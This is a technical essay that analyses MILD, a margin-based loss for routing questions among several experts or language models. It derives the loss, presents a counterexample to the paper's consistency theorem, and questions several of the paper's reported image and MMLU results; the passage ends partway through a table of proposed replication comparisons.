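Balancing solved about 22 more problems, but each additional one took roughly 1.9 million extra tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that the balanced variants gained only by choosing token-intensive actions more often. The label scores reflect the change of objective. Accuracy fell from 56.3 to 48.0 percent, while macro-F1, which weights all labels equally, rose from 23.1 to 30.1.

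In the last row of the table, always self-correcting solved 12 percentage points more problems than the balanced router with a third of the tokens, so it is better however tokens are weighed against solved problems. It used a more token-intensive protocol than the label far more often than either router did, but most of these mistakes wasted relatively few tokens. Self-correction uses about 29,000 more tokens than a direct attempt, whereas unnecessary deliberation uses about 600,000 more.

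The routers' training loss penalized these mistakes equally, so the experiment tests class weights only with a loss that omits real costs. The experiment also used simple models, and a different router might gain more from the same weights. In Cortes and colleagues' Qwen experiment, for instance, class-weighted cross-entropy and LDAM both improved on plain cross-entropy, though neither matched MILD.

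## A cost-sensitive loss with a separate margin for each expert

MILD, short for Margin-based Imbalanced Learning to Defer, keeps the reward-weighted cross-entropy and adds one number per expert, the margin parameter. Cortes and colleagues derive it by treating deferral as a classification problem with the experts as classes and giving each class its own margin.

### From rewards to labelled inputs

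Up to a constant, the deferral loss is the sum of the rewards of the experts that the router did not pick. In MILD, an expert's reward is the sum of the other experts' costs. Let $\bar w_k(x)$ be the average reward of expert $k$ on input $x$, and define

$$C(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\bar w_k(x),\qquad q_k(x)=\frac{\bar w_k(x)}{C(x)} .$$

The reward shares $q_k(x)$ add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities, and the average deferral loss becomes

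$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[C(x)\sum_{k=1}^{p}q_k(x)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)\neq k]\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

The first term is the router's expected penalty in a classification problem where a random input $x$ gets expert $k$ as its label with probability $q_k(x)$, and the router incurs a penalty of $C(x)$ if it picks a different expert. This is ordinary classification except that mistakes on some inputs carry larger penalties than on others, which is why Cortes and colleagues call it cost-sensitive.

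At the firm with the two language models, a tax question that only the specialist can answer gets the label "specialist" with probability 96 percent and a weight of 1.35. A question that both models can answer gets the same label with probability 86 percent, but a weight of only 0.35. The label probabilities are similar, so the weights reflect most of the difference in how serious a mistake would be.

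### Dividing the lead by a margin

Suppose the lottery has assigned expert $k$ to an input. The router's lead is the score of expert $k$ minus the highest score among the others, and the router is right if the lead is positive. A margin loss asks for more than that:

$$\Phi_{\rho}(u)=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,1-u/\rho)\big).$$

The margin loss applies the full penalty when the lead $u$ is zero or negative. The penalty then falls linearly, reaching zero when the lead reaches $\rho$. MILD gives each expert its own $\rho_k$, so an example labelled "generalist" may need a larger lead to avoid a penalty than one labelled "specialist".

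The flat parts of $\Phi_\rho$ have no gradient, so training uses a smooth logistic loss instead:

$$\ell_\rho(f,x,k)=\log\sum_{k'=1}^{p}\exp\!\Big(\frac{f(x,k')-f(x,k)}{\rho_k}\Big).$$

There is no need to draw labels at random in practice, because the training data contain the rewards. With $m$ training examples, MILD minimises

$$\lambda\|f\|^2+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{p}w_k(x_i,y_i)\,\ell_\rho(f,x_i,k),$$

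where $w_k$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large parameters. When every margin parameter is 1, this is the familiar weighted cross-entropy.

Multiplying all the margins by the same factor is equivalent to dividing all the scores by that factor. This changes how strongly the penalty affects training and how fast training proceeds, though not which expert a fully flexible router would choose. For example, setting three margins to 1/3 each triples the score differences inside the loss, so training with equal margins can still differ from training with plain cross-entropy.

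### The bound behind the cube root

The separate margins come from *Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on rare labels. Its algorithm, IMMAX (Imbalanced Margin Maximization), uses the same logistic loss, but with classes in place of experts and equal weight on every example. MILD extends the analysis to penalties that vary with the input.

Both papers justify the margins with a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the loss on new data. For MILD, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every router $f$ in the family satisfies

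$$\mathcal{E}(f)\;\le\;\widehat{\mathcal{E}}_{\rho}(f)\;+\;\frac{4\sqrt2\,pF}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{m_jX_j^2}{\rho_j^2}}\;+\;3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The left side is the expected penalty in the lottery, and $\widehat{\mathcal{E}}_\rho$ is the average margin loss on $m$ training pairs of an input and an expert. The middle term measures how much the router could overfit, where $F$ bounds the size of the router's parameters, $X_j$ bounds the length of the feature vectors for expert $j$, and $m_j$ is the number of training pairs labelled with that expert. Larger margins shrink the middle term but raise the average margin loss, because they require bigger leads.

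To choose the margins, Cortes and colleagues hold their sum fixed and minimise the middle term. Setting the derivative of $\sum_j m_jX_j^2/\rho_j^2$ equal to the same constant for every expert makes $m_jX_j^2/\rho_j^3$ equal across experts, so

$$\rho_j\;\propto\;\big(m_jX_j^2\big)^{1/3}.$$

If the features have similar lengths, the margin grows with the cube root of the expert's frequency. At a 9:1 ratio, the generalist's margin is $9^{1/3}\approx2.08$ times the specialist's. These margins lower the middle term by about 15 percent compared with equal margins.

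When a boundary can separate two classes perfectly, the two margins fill the gap between the classes, so widening one narrows the other and their sum stays fixed. When the classes overlap, fixing the sum does not fix the first term of the bound, so the cube-root rule minimises only part of the bound. *Balancing the Scales* therefore recommends the rule as a starting point for a search.

Tuning can move the margins far from the cube-root rule in either direction. Both papers normalise the starting values to add up to 1, then try adding every whole number from −5 to 5 to each. Margins must be positive, which leaves six usable values per expert. With two experts at 9:1, the generalist's margin can range from an eighth of the specialist's to over 17 times as large.

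The bound is also too loose to distinguish a good router from a collapsed one. With two experts, scores of at most 1 in absolute value, margins that add up to 1 and 4,000 training pairs, the middle term is 0.31 for cube-root margins and 0.36 for equal ones. In the example with the better flag, the collapsed router's loss is only 0.035 above the best attainable loss. Reducing the middle term to 0.035 would take about 305,000 pairs.

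The bound does not exactly match the objective that MILD minimises. The proof assumes penalties of at most 1, so the rewards may need rescaling. It also treats the training set as randomly labelled pairs, whereas MILD uses all the rewards of each example at once. The natural logarithm in $\ell_\rho$ must also be divided by $\ln 2$ so that the loss stays above the margin loss everywhere. The basic result still holds, whether or not the loss is consistent.

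### Why LDAM recommends the opposite

LDAM gives the larger margin to the rarer class, in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$. For LDAM, Cao and colleagues prove that, with two classes, adding a bias term to a network can widen one margin at the expense of the other while the total stays the same. They then divide that total to minimise a bound on the balanced error. *Balancing the Scales* starts from a similar trade-off but minimises a bound on the ordinary error, in which common classes count for more, so it gives them the larger margins.

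The exponents differ because the two bounds combine their terms differently. The bound of Cao and colleagues adds up one term per class, and weighting those terms by frequency would give $n^{1/4}$. *Balancing the Scales* takes the square root of a sum of squares, which is never larger than the plain sum, and this tighter expression leads to $n^{1/3}$. At 9:1 the difference is modest, with ratios of 1.73 and 2.08 respectively.

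On perfectly separated data, the choice of margins determines which expert gets the inputs in the gap. Suppose the nearest generalist and specialist examples lie one unit apart. With cube-root margins and a weak penalty, the boundary is 0.675 units from the generalist's example and 0.325 from the specialist's, so most new inputs in between go to the generalist. With margins proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, the boundary would be only 0.37 units from the generalist's example.

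*Balancing the Scales* tested IMMAX with a standard image network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, after removing examples from some classes. The test sets had the same imbalance as the training sets, so the score was ordinary accuracy. IMMAX had the highest accuracy in all 18 comparisons, beating the runner-up by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points. It also had more values to tune, with a margin for each class or group of classes, while most of the other methods had one or none.

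Inverse-frequency weights did badly in the same tests. On Tiny ImageNet, with the most common class 200 times as frequent as the rarest, they reached 48.2 percent accuracy, compared with 61.7 percent for plain cross-entropy and 65.2 percent for IMMAX. For logit adjustment, values of $\tau$ below 1 worked better than the usual 1. Both findings fit the earlier argument that full balancing moves the threshold too far when the goal is to minimize ordinary errors.

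### Which expert the loss prefers

With overlapping experts, MILD's margins have a different effect. Consider a router that can fit any scores at a given input. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives, for every expert $j$,

$$\frac{\bar w_j}{\rho_j}=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{\bar w_k}{\rho_k}\,s_j^{(k)},$$

where $s_j^{(k)}$ is the softmax value of expert $j$ after dividing all scores by $\rho_k$. Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the scores. An expert with a higher score therefore has a larger softmax value in every term on the right, and so a larger $\bar w_j/\rho_j$ on the left. The router ends up choosing

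$$\arg\max_k\;\frac{\bar w_k(x)}{\rho_k},$$

whereas the deferral loss calls for the largest $\bar w_k(x)$.

With two experts, the first wins when its share of the reward exceeds $\rho_1/(\rho_1+\rho_2)$. At a 9:1 ratio with cube-root margins, the generalist needs 67.5 percent of the reward instead of 50, and the specialist needs 32.5 percent. The larger margin therefore works against the dominant expert on noisy inputs, although it moved the boundary in that expert's favour on separated data.

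Cortes and colleagues describe only the first of these effects, that MILD raises the confidence threshold for the dominant model and so makes it easier to hand work to specialists. They call the confidence required "exponentially higher", but the increase from 50 to 67.5 percent is considerable, not exponential.

A fully flexible router trained with MILD makes the same choices as one trained with a cross-entropy that multiplies each expert's reward by $1/\rho_k$. With cube-root margins, this weighting is milder than inverse-coverage weighting, which lowered the specialist's threshold to 10 percent. The next table again uses the flag that marks 80 percent of the specialist's inputs.

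| False alarms | Specialist right on flagged inputs | Best loss | Cube-root margins | Inverse-coverage weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 10% | 47% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 15% | 37% | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 30% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Cube-root margins cause wrong decisions when the specialist's chance of being right is between 32.5 and 50 percent. Each of these decisions adds at most 0.35 to the expected loss, compared with at most 0.8 for inverse-coverage weights.

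They also avoid the worst failure of inverse-coverage weights, which sent every input to the specialist in the example of overlapping experts. Under TDEF's formula, the specialist's reward share in that example was 54 percent on its own inputs and 18 percent on all others. A threshold of 32.5 percent lies between these shares, so the router chooses correctly on both groups of inputs.

### What counts as an expert's frequency

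The rule depends on $m_j$, the frequency of expert $j$. For deferral, the derivation defines this frequency through the lottery, as the expert's average reward share rather than the number of inputs on which it has the lowest cost. With two experts, the two measures agree when exactly one expert is right on each input and neither has a price. They differ in the overlapping example, where expert coverage gives the generalist a threshold of 67.5 percent and average reward shares give 61 or 62 percent, depending on the reward formula.

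With three experts and uneven prices, the distinction can determine which expert the router chooses. The Qwen models cost 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 and had 31.2, 12.0 and 56.8 percent of the expert coverage. The cube roots of these shares are about 0.68, 0.49 and 0.83. If we ignore feature lengths, a fully flexible router trained with margins in that ratio would choose as follows.

| Models that are right | Lowest-cost model | MILD's choice with coverage-based margins | Added cost |
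|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Smallest | Middle | 0.5 |
| Only the largest | Largest | Middle | 0.6 |
| Only the middle one | Middle | Middle | 0 |
| None | Smallest | Middle | 0.5 |

The middle model has the lowest coverage and therefore the smallest margin, which inflates its reward on every row. Average reward shares are much more even. If they were 27, 33 and 40 percent, the margins would be nearly equal and the router would pick the lowest-cost model in all four cases. Anyone implementing the rule with prices should therefore compute the frequencies from the rewards rather than from a count of winners.

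### Testing the consistency claim

Besides the generalisation bound, Cortes and colleagues state that MILD's loss is consistent for any positive margins. For a family containing all functions, their inequality reads

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(f)-\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}^*\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{MILD}}(f)-\mathcal{E}_{\text{MILD}}^*}\,,$$

where each star marks the lowest value any function can reach. A router that minimises MILD's loss should then also minimise the deferral loss. But the preference for the largest $\bar w_k/\rho_k$ contradicts this whenever the margins are unequal enough to change the order.

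A single type of question is enough for a counterexample. Suppose the generalist alone is right with probability 0.6, the specialist alone with probability 0.4, and neither has a price. The reward shares are then 0.6 and 0.4. Let the margins be 2 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, which is what the cube-root rule prescribes when the generalist is eight times as frequent overall. If $t$ is the generalist's score minus the specialist's, MILD's loss is

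$$0.6\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-t/2}\big)+0.4\,\log\!\big(1+e^{t}\big).$$

| Score gap $t$ | MILD's loss | Router's pick | Deferral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.37 | 0.684 | Specialist | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.693 | Tie | – |
| +0.41 | 0.725 | Generalist | 0.4 |

The first row is the minimum, and it selects the worse expert, so more data would only bring the router closer to the wrong choice. In that row, the left side of the inequality is 0.2 and the right side is zero, so the inequality is false.

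The error is in the appendix, in the proof of the theorem. The proof compares the router's scores with a version in which two experts' scores are altered but the sum of the exponentials stays the same. According to equation 11, the sum also stays the same when the scores are divided by any expert's margin. This is true when that margin is 1, but not in general. Suppose the two exponentials are 1 and 4, and the alteration changes both to 2.5, so that each pair adds up to 5. With a margin of 2, each exponential becomes its square root, and the original pair then adds up to 3 while the altered pair adds up to about 3.16.

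If all the margins are equal, rescaling the scores fixes the proof, and the loss is consistent. The constant $\sqrt2$ may still need adjusting, because the proof leaves the weight $C(x)$ out of the deferral side. If $C(x)$ can exceed 1, the constant has to be multiplied by the square root of the maximum of $C(x)$. In the Qwen experiment the largest total reward is 9.4, so the constant would be about 4.3.

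*Balancing the Scales* proves consistency only for the truncated loss built from $\Phi_\rho$, for which unequal margins are harmless. In the counterexample, giving the generalist a lead of 2 removes the loss on its examples and leaves a loss of 0.4 on the specialist's, less than the 0.6 from favouring the specialist. The logistic loss never levels off like this. The 2026 theorem was meant to extend the guarantee to the logistic version, including the IMMAX loss, but the counterexample applies there too.

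The 2025 paper uses a similar one-input argument against class weights. If one class is slightly more likely on an input but the other has the larger weight, predicting the wrong class gives the lower weighted loss. The ideal choices under MILD and IMMAX are the same as under a loss with weights $1/\rho_k$, so the same objection applies to them.

A theorem in Scott (2010), *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, covers the general two-expert case. It concerns "uneven margin" losses of the form $\phi(t)$ for one class and $\beta\,\phi(-\gamma t)$ for the other, where $\phi$ is convex. For ordinary errors, such a loss leads to the right decisions only if $\beta=1/\gamma$ and $\phi$ slopes downwards at zero. In MILD, $\gamma$ is the ratio of the two margins and $\beta$ is always 1, so the loss can meet this condition only when the margins are equal.

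The condition also points to a repair, which is to multiply each expert's term by its margin:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{p}\rho_k\,w_k(x,y)\,\ell_\rho(f,x,k).$$

The extra factor cancels the $1/\rho_k$ in the gradient. By the ordering argument above, the best scores then rank the experts by $\bar w_k$ for any number of experts. The margins can still affect a router with limited capacity or data, but they no longer change the threshold for one that fits perfectly.

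The same issue may affect a loss for the balanced error. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) combines inverse-frequency weights with class-specific margins and claims that the resulting loss is consistent for the balanced error. If the margins divide score differences in a logistic loss, the ideal prediction is the class whose probability is largest after dividing by both its frequency and its margin. The balanced error requires dividing by frequency alone, so unequal margins would again shift the decision.

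Neither the ICML 2026 page for the paper by Cortes and colleagues nor Google's publication record mentions a correction to the theorem.

### Adding the same reward to every expert

The reward formulas are also no longer equivalent when the margins are unequal, because the router then compares ratios, and adding the same amount to both rewards brings their ratio closer to 1.

Keep the margins at 2.08 to 1, so that the generalist needs 67.5 percent of the reward, and suppose neither expert has a price.

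| Accuracy, generalist and specialist | Generalist's share, one minus own cost | Generalist's share, sum of others' costs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 60% (specialist chosen) | 80% (generalist chosen) |
| 30% and 10% | 75% (generalist chosen) | 56% (specialist chosen) |

The generalist is the better choice in both rows. TDEF's formula gets the first row wrong, and MILD's formula gets the second wrong. The formula based on others' costs is safer when most experts are usually right, and the one based on an expert's own cost is safer on questions that most experts get wrong.

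Prices can cause the same reversal. Suppose both experts in the first row start charging 0.50 per question. The fee raises the cost of every choice equally, so the best choice stays the same. But it also adds 0.50 to both rewards in MILD's formula, so the generalist's share falls from 80 to 60 percent. A router trained with these margins would switch to the specialist, at an extra expected cost of 0.30 per question.

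### A threshold shift for small samples

The generalisation bound does not depend on the faulty proof, so it still holds, though it is loose. The margins also keep their practical effect. Like logit adjustment, they can correct a router that underestimates the specialist for lack of examples.

The penalised router from the earlier examples illustrates this. Its only input is the flag, and its penalty has the common default strength. The margins are 1.35 for the generalist and 0.65 for the specialist, which keeps their ratio at the cube root of 9:1 and their average at 1. The table shows where each router sends the flagged inputs when the training data are perfectly representative.

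| Training examples | False alarms | Best choice | Plain cross-entropy | MILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | Specialist | Generalist | Specialist |
| 100 | 10% | Generalist | Generalist | Generalist |
| 1,000 | 5% | Specialist | Specialist | Specialist |
| 1,000 | 10% | Generalist | Generalist | Specialist |

With 100 examples, MILD restores routing to the specialist for inputs with the better flag and still sends inputs with the weaker flag to the generalist, though by only 0.02 in the score. With 1,000 examples, the penalty matters less. Plain cross-entropy then works without correction, and MILD produces the routing error implied by its ideal threshold.

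With the same margins, 100 examples and the better flag, the repaired loss still leaves the specialist's score on flagged inputs about 0.4 below the generalist's, which is slightly worse than with plain cross-entropy. In this example, MILD's benefit therefore comes entirely from the shift that makes it inconsistent. A user with plenty of data has little reason to accept that shift, and one with little data should choose its size by held-out deferral loss, with equal margins among the candidates.

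## Experiments with expert-specific margins

Cortes and colleagues compared MILD with TDEF on image classification and on routing questions to language models. MILD had the lower average loss in every reported comparison. However, the methods differ in more than their margins, and several of the figures are hard to reconcile with one another.

### Images with specialised experts

The experiments used four standard image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed house-number digits) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). Each expert specialised in a block of classes, with the classes split 70/20/10, 50/20/20/10 or 40/20/20/10/10 percent between blocks. Synthetic experts were always right on their own classes and guessed at random on the rest. Trained experts were networks trained on all the images in their own classes and 1 percent of the others. Cortes and colleagues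 tested the trained experts on every dataset except Tiny ImageNet. They trained both methods for 200 epochs with the same optimiser settings and averaged the results over five runs.

MILD had the lower loss in all 42 of these comparisons. The table gives the results for the 70/20/10 split when only errors counted.

| Experts | Images | TDEF's loss | MILD's loss | First expert's share, TDEF | First expert's share, MILD |
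|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | CIFAR-10 | 0.052 | 0.040 | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| Synthetic | CIFAR-100 | 0.240 | 0.227 | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Synthetic | SVHN | 0.047 | 0.025 | 83.3% | 80.3% |
| Synthetic | Tiny ImageNet | 0.349 | 0.337 | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| Trained | CIFAR-10 | 0.117 | 0.106 | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Trained | CIFAR-100 | 0.437 | 0.427 | 87.6% | 76.7% |
| Trained | SVHN | 0.075 | 0.058 | 51.6% | 77.2% |

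A lower loss did not always mean less use of the dominant expert. In the 21 comparisons that counted only errors, MILD sent the first expert fewer images than TDEF did in 11 cases and more in 10.

The largest increase was on SVHN with trained experts, where the first expert's share rose from 51.6 to 77.2 percent. The 70/20/10 split is by class, but some digits are more common than others, and the first expert's seven digits make up about 80 percent of the test images. The TDEF router was therefore underusing the first expert. At least 28 percent of all images showed one of the first expert's digits but went to another expert. Since the whole system was wrong on only 7.5 percent of images, the other experts must have answered at least 73 percent of these correctly.

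TDEF's reward formula may explain this on its own, without the margins. When all three experts are right about an image, TDEF rewards them equally, which pulls the router towards an even split. In the same case, MILD's formula sets all three rewards to zero, so the image has no influence on the router.

On Tiny ImageNet, always choosing the first expert would have given a lower loss than either router in both tests. A synthetic expert that knows 70 percent of the classes and guesses among 200 labels on the rest has an error rate of about 0.299, compared with losses of 0.349 for TDEF and 0.337 for MILD. MILD sent 70.7, 19.3 and 10.1 percent of the images to the three experts, which almost exactly matches their coverage, but it sent about a third of the images to the wrong expert. With the 50/20/20/10 split, always using the first expert would give a loss of 0.498, while TDEF reached 0.529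 and MILD 0.507.

The benefit of the margins did not consistently shrink as coverage became more even, although it should have if they work by correcting imbalance. With synthetic experts, MILD's average advantage was 1.5 percentage points at 70/20/10 and 1.9 points at 40/20/20/10/10. With trained experts, it was 1.3 and 1.2 points, respectively. The flatter splits also have more experts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance, and Cortes and colleagues did not test equal coverage.

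In a second set of image tests, the loss included a penalty for using each expert, equal to the share of classes that expert covered. A synthetic expert with 70 percent coverage then has a loss of 0.7 plus an error rate of about 0.3, and one with 10 percent coverage has a loss of 0.1 plus about 0.9. Always choosing the same expert therefore gives a loss of about 1, whichever expert it is, so the dominant expert loses its overall advantage. On CIFAR-10 with the 70/20/10 split, MILD reduced the loss from 0.595 to 0.578, compared with 0.54 for perfect routing. Cortes and colleagues describe MILD as moving images from the first expert, which has a high penalty, to experts with lower penalties. But in 7 of the 12 comparisons that used these penalties with synthetic experts, the first expert's share of images went up.

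Cortes and colleagues call TDEF the only existing method designed for two-stage deferral with several experts, although three of the four researchers had proposed another in 2025. In that earlier paper, Mao and colleagues compared their new loss with TDEF on the same four image collections, using three synthetic experts that covered 30, 30 and 40 percent of the classes. The new loss gave accuracy 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points higher, which they describe as comparable.

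Exactly one expert was right on each image in that experiment, so the two formulas gave identical rewards. The difference must therefore come from chance or from implementation details, such as whether the baseline fixes one expert's score. MILD's gains on CIFAR-100 are not much larger, at about one point.

### The 90/10 image test

The largest improvements come from the 90/10 test with two trained experts, which Cortes and colleagues also ran on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

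| Images | TDEF's loss | MILD's loss | Second expert's share, TDEF | Second expert's share, MILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0810 | 0.0125 | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0881 | 0.0192 | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| SVHN | 0.0782 | 0.0086 | 2.5% | 10.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the second expert should receive a tenth of the images. MILD sent it close to that share, and the loss fell by 85 percent. At face value, this is the best evidence that MILD can restore the use of a specialist that TDEF underuses.

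However, the CIFAR-100 losses are difficult to explain. A loss of 0.019 in the 90/10 test means the system classified 98 percent of the images correctly. In the 70/20/10 test, with experts trained in the same way, MILD had a loss of 0.427, which means it classified only 57 percent correctly. Yet the 90/10 test should be harder for the first expert, which has to tell 90 classes apart instead of 70.

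Perfect experts would not account for the difference either. With synthetic experts at 70/20/10, which make no errors on their own classes, MILD still had a CIFAR-100 loss of 0.227 because it misrouted many images. Choosing between two experts is easier than choosing among three, but Cortes and colleagues describe no change that would explain a loss less than a twentieth of that in the milder test with trained experts.

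The CIFAR-10 figures are open to a similar question. If both experts were perfect on their own classes and useless on all others, a router that sends 2.06 percent of the images to the second expert would be wrong on at least 7.94 percent. TDEF's reported loss is 8.10 percent, which leaves at most 0.16 percentage points for ordinary classification errors by the first expert. Yet in the milder test with trained experts, TDEF was wrong on 11.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images.

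### Three language models, counting only errors

The Qwen experiment used questions from MMLU. For the router, Cortes and colleagues fine-tuned a very small version of DeBERTa, a text encoder, for five epochs.

| Costs | Router | Loss | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | TDEF | 0.438 ± 0.080 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Errors only | MILD | 0.425 ± 0.080 | 83.3% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
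| Errors only | Oracle | not reported | 82.2% | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Errors and prices | TDEF | 0.928 ± 0.030 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Errors and prices | MILD | 0.813 ± 0.040 | 17.9% | 8.3% | 73.8% |
| Errors and prices | Oracle | not reported | 31.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% |

When only errors counted, MILD divided the questions among the models in nearly the same shares as the oracle, but its loss was just 0.013 below TDEF's. The oracle's loss would be about 0.26, because on 17.8 percent of the questions the largest model was wrong and a smaller one was right. MILD sent almost as many questions, 16.6 percent, to the smaller models, but given its small gain over TDEF, most of those switches must have made no difference or cancelled each other out.

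The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, and a difference of 0.013 is small compared with 0.080. If both routers faced the same questions in each run, the difference could be more reliable than these standard deviations suggest, but Cortes and colleagues do not report the difference for each run.

The spread of 0.080 is surprisingly large. A router that sends 99.6 percent of questions to one model makes nearly the same choices in every run, so its loss on a fixed test set should hardly change. Even drawing 2,000 new questions for each run would produce a spread of only about 0.011. A spread of 0.080 corresponds to samples of about 40 questions, although a standard deviation estimated from five runs is imprecise.

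### The same models with prices

With the three models priced at 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, TDEF sent every question to the smallest, while MILD used all three and reduced the loss from 0.928 to 0.813. In their summary for general readers, Cortes and colleagues describe this as preventing a collapse onto the cheap model.

That collapse may have been close to the best policy. Using the largest model instead of the smallest lowers the overall loss only where its accuracy lead exceeds 0.9, and using the middle model does so only where its lead exceeds 0.5. The largest model answered about 56 percent of the questions correctly in the error-only test, so a router can probably identify few questions that justify using it. If its lead averaged 0.6 on the 17.9 percent of questions that MILD sent to it, sending them there instead of to the smallest model would have raised the overall loss by 0.054.

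TDEF may also have been at a disadvantage in this test. Without rescaled costs, the reward formula of Mao and colleagues never gives the largest model a positive reward at a price of 1.0, so TDEF could not have learned to choose that model for any kind of question. Cortes and colleagues mention rescaling but do not say whether they did so before training TDEF. The same doubt applies to the priced image tests, where a wrong answer from the first expert costs up to 1.7.

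### A loss below the oracle's

MILD's priced loss is lower than an oracle should be able to reach on the same questions. TDEF always chose the smallest model, which gave a loss of 0.928. Perfect routing could lower that loss by at most about 0.091, as calculated earlier, so the oracle's loss would be about 0.837.

MILD's own shares imply a stricter limit. Even if every call to the largest model saved 0.1 and every call to the middle model saved 0.5, the most that either can save, its loss would be at least

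$$0.928-(0.179\times0.1+0.083\times0.5)\approx0.869 .$$

The reported 0.813 is lower than both. Random differences between test samples could explain some of the gap, given spreads of 0.030 and 0.040, but only if the two methods were tested on different questions or different answers. Cortes and colleagues do not mention such a difference.

TDEF's priced loss implies that the smallest model's accuracy is only 17.2 percent, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, but the error-only results suggest about 30.8 percent. In those results, the largest model was right on about 56.2 percent of the questions and had the lowest cost on 82.2 percent, counting ties in its favour. The difference, 26.0 percent, must be questions that no model answered correctly. With prices, the smallest model has the lowest cost on these questions and on all those it answers correctly, which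 together make up 56.8 percent. Subtracting the 26.0 percent leaves an accuracy of about 30.8 percent.

| Source of the smallest model's accuracy | Accuracy | Loss of always using the smallest | Oracle's loss | MILD's reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDEF's priced loss | 17.2% | 0.928 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| Oracle shares and error-only loss | 30.8% | 0.792 | 0.701 | 0.813 |

MILD does better than the oracle on the first set of figures, but slightly worse than always using the smallest model on the second.

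### Too few questions in the two subjects

Cortes and colleagues state that they used 4,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions from two MMLU subjects, high-school mathematics and high-school world history. The whole benchmark has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). For these two subjects, the documentation for the testing tool EvalScope (*MMLU*) lists 270 test questions in mathematics and 237 in world history. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue (*hendrycks test*) lists another 65 development and validation questions. The total is 572, less than a tenth of the 6,000 needed for the experiment.

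The catalogue also lists 99,842 auxiliary training questions under each subject. Some of the 4,000 training questions may have come from this auxiliary set, but it is not specific to mathematics or history and would not explain where the 2,000 test questions came from.

Repeated questions would be a more serious problem. If Cortes and colleagues drew 6,000 questions with repetition from the 572 available, nearly every test question would also have appeared in training. The router could then memorize which model answered each question correctly, so its test loss would be a poor measure of how well it routes new questions.

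### Other baselines and the effect of the margins

Cortes and colleagues tested further losses and three versions of MILD in the priced setting.

| Training loss | Deferral loss |
|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.985 ± 0.038 |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 0.942 ± 0.045 |
| TDEF | 0.928 ± 0.030 |
| LDAM | 0.915 ± 0.035 |
| MILD, all margins 1/3 | 0.884 ± 0.055 |
| MILD, cube-root margins | 0.822 ± 0.042 |
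| MILD, tuned margins | 0.813 ± 0.040 |

Plain and class-weighted cross-entropy both had higher average losses than always using the smallest model. LDAM's average loss was 0.013 lower than the smallest model's, well within the spread. Cortes and colleagues point out that these methods either ignore how costs vary from question to question or rely on overall frequencies. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of MILD's margins with the effect of training on the actual costs.

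The three versions of MILD give more direct evidence about the margins. With equal margins, MILD's loss was 0.044 lower than TDEF's, which is 38 percent of the total improvement of 0.115. This part of the improvement cannot come from treating experts differently, but it may come from the reward formula or from the scale of the scores, which margins of 1/3 also change.

Changing from equal to cube-root margins lowered the loss by another 0.062, the largest step, and tuning lowered it by a further 0.009. Cortes and colleagues conclude that the theoretical bound directly drives the algorithm's success, but if the runs were independent, the 0.062 step is only about two standard errors. Both results with unequal margins are also below the 0.837 estimated for the oracle, so the size of that step is as uncertain as the main result.

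Cortes and colleagues do not report the margin values. If they calculated the margins from coverage, a router that fitted the loss perfectly would choose the middle model for every question. The tuned version chose it for only 8.3 percent of questions, so either the margins were different or the router was far from a perfect fit.

### Noisy costs and a 95/5 split

In another test, Cortes and colleagues randomly varied the costs used in training by 20 percent. TDEF's loss rose from 0.928 to 1.054, while MILD's rose only from 0.813 to 0.826. TDEF's new loss is higher than the loss from always choosing the smallest model, so the noise must have led it to use more expensive models without enough benefit.

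Noise with a mean of zero leaves the expected costs unchanged, so with unlimited data it would not affect the ideal router for either loss. The result therefore suggests that MILD overfits less to a limited training set, but it does not show whether this comes from its margins or its reward formula.

Cortes and colleagues also changed the prices so that the largest model was the best choice for 95 percent of the questions. TDEF sent every question to that model and had a loss of 0.950 ± 0.030. MILD sent 5.4 percent of the questions to smaller models and had a loss of 0.885 ± 0.032.

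This gap also seems larger than the set-up allows. The largest model can be best on 95 percent of questions only if neither smaller model is cheaper, because a cheaper model would be the better choice whenever both were right or both were wrong. Switching a question to a smaller model can then save at most 1, the penalty for an error, so switching 5.4 percent of questions can save at most 0.054. The reported saving is 0.065. The excess is small compared with the spread between runs, but even a saving of 0.054 would require every switch to correct an error at no extra price.

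### What a decisive replication would measure

A replication should keep the training and test questions separate and publish every model's answer to every question. Anyone could then calculate the oracle's loss and the loss from always choosing any given model on the test questions, and so spot impossible results. Comparing the routers question by question would also give a confidence interval for the difference in their losses.

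MILD changes several things at once, so the replication would need intermediate versions to separate their effects.

| Comparison | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
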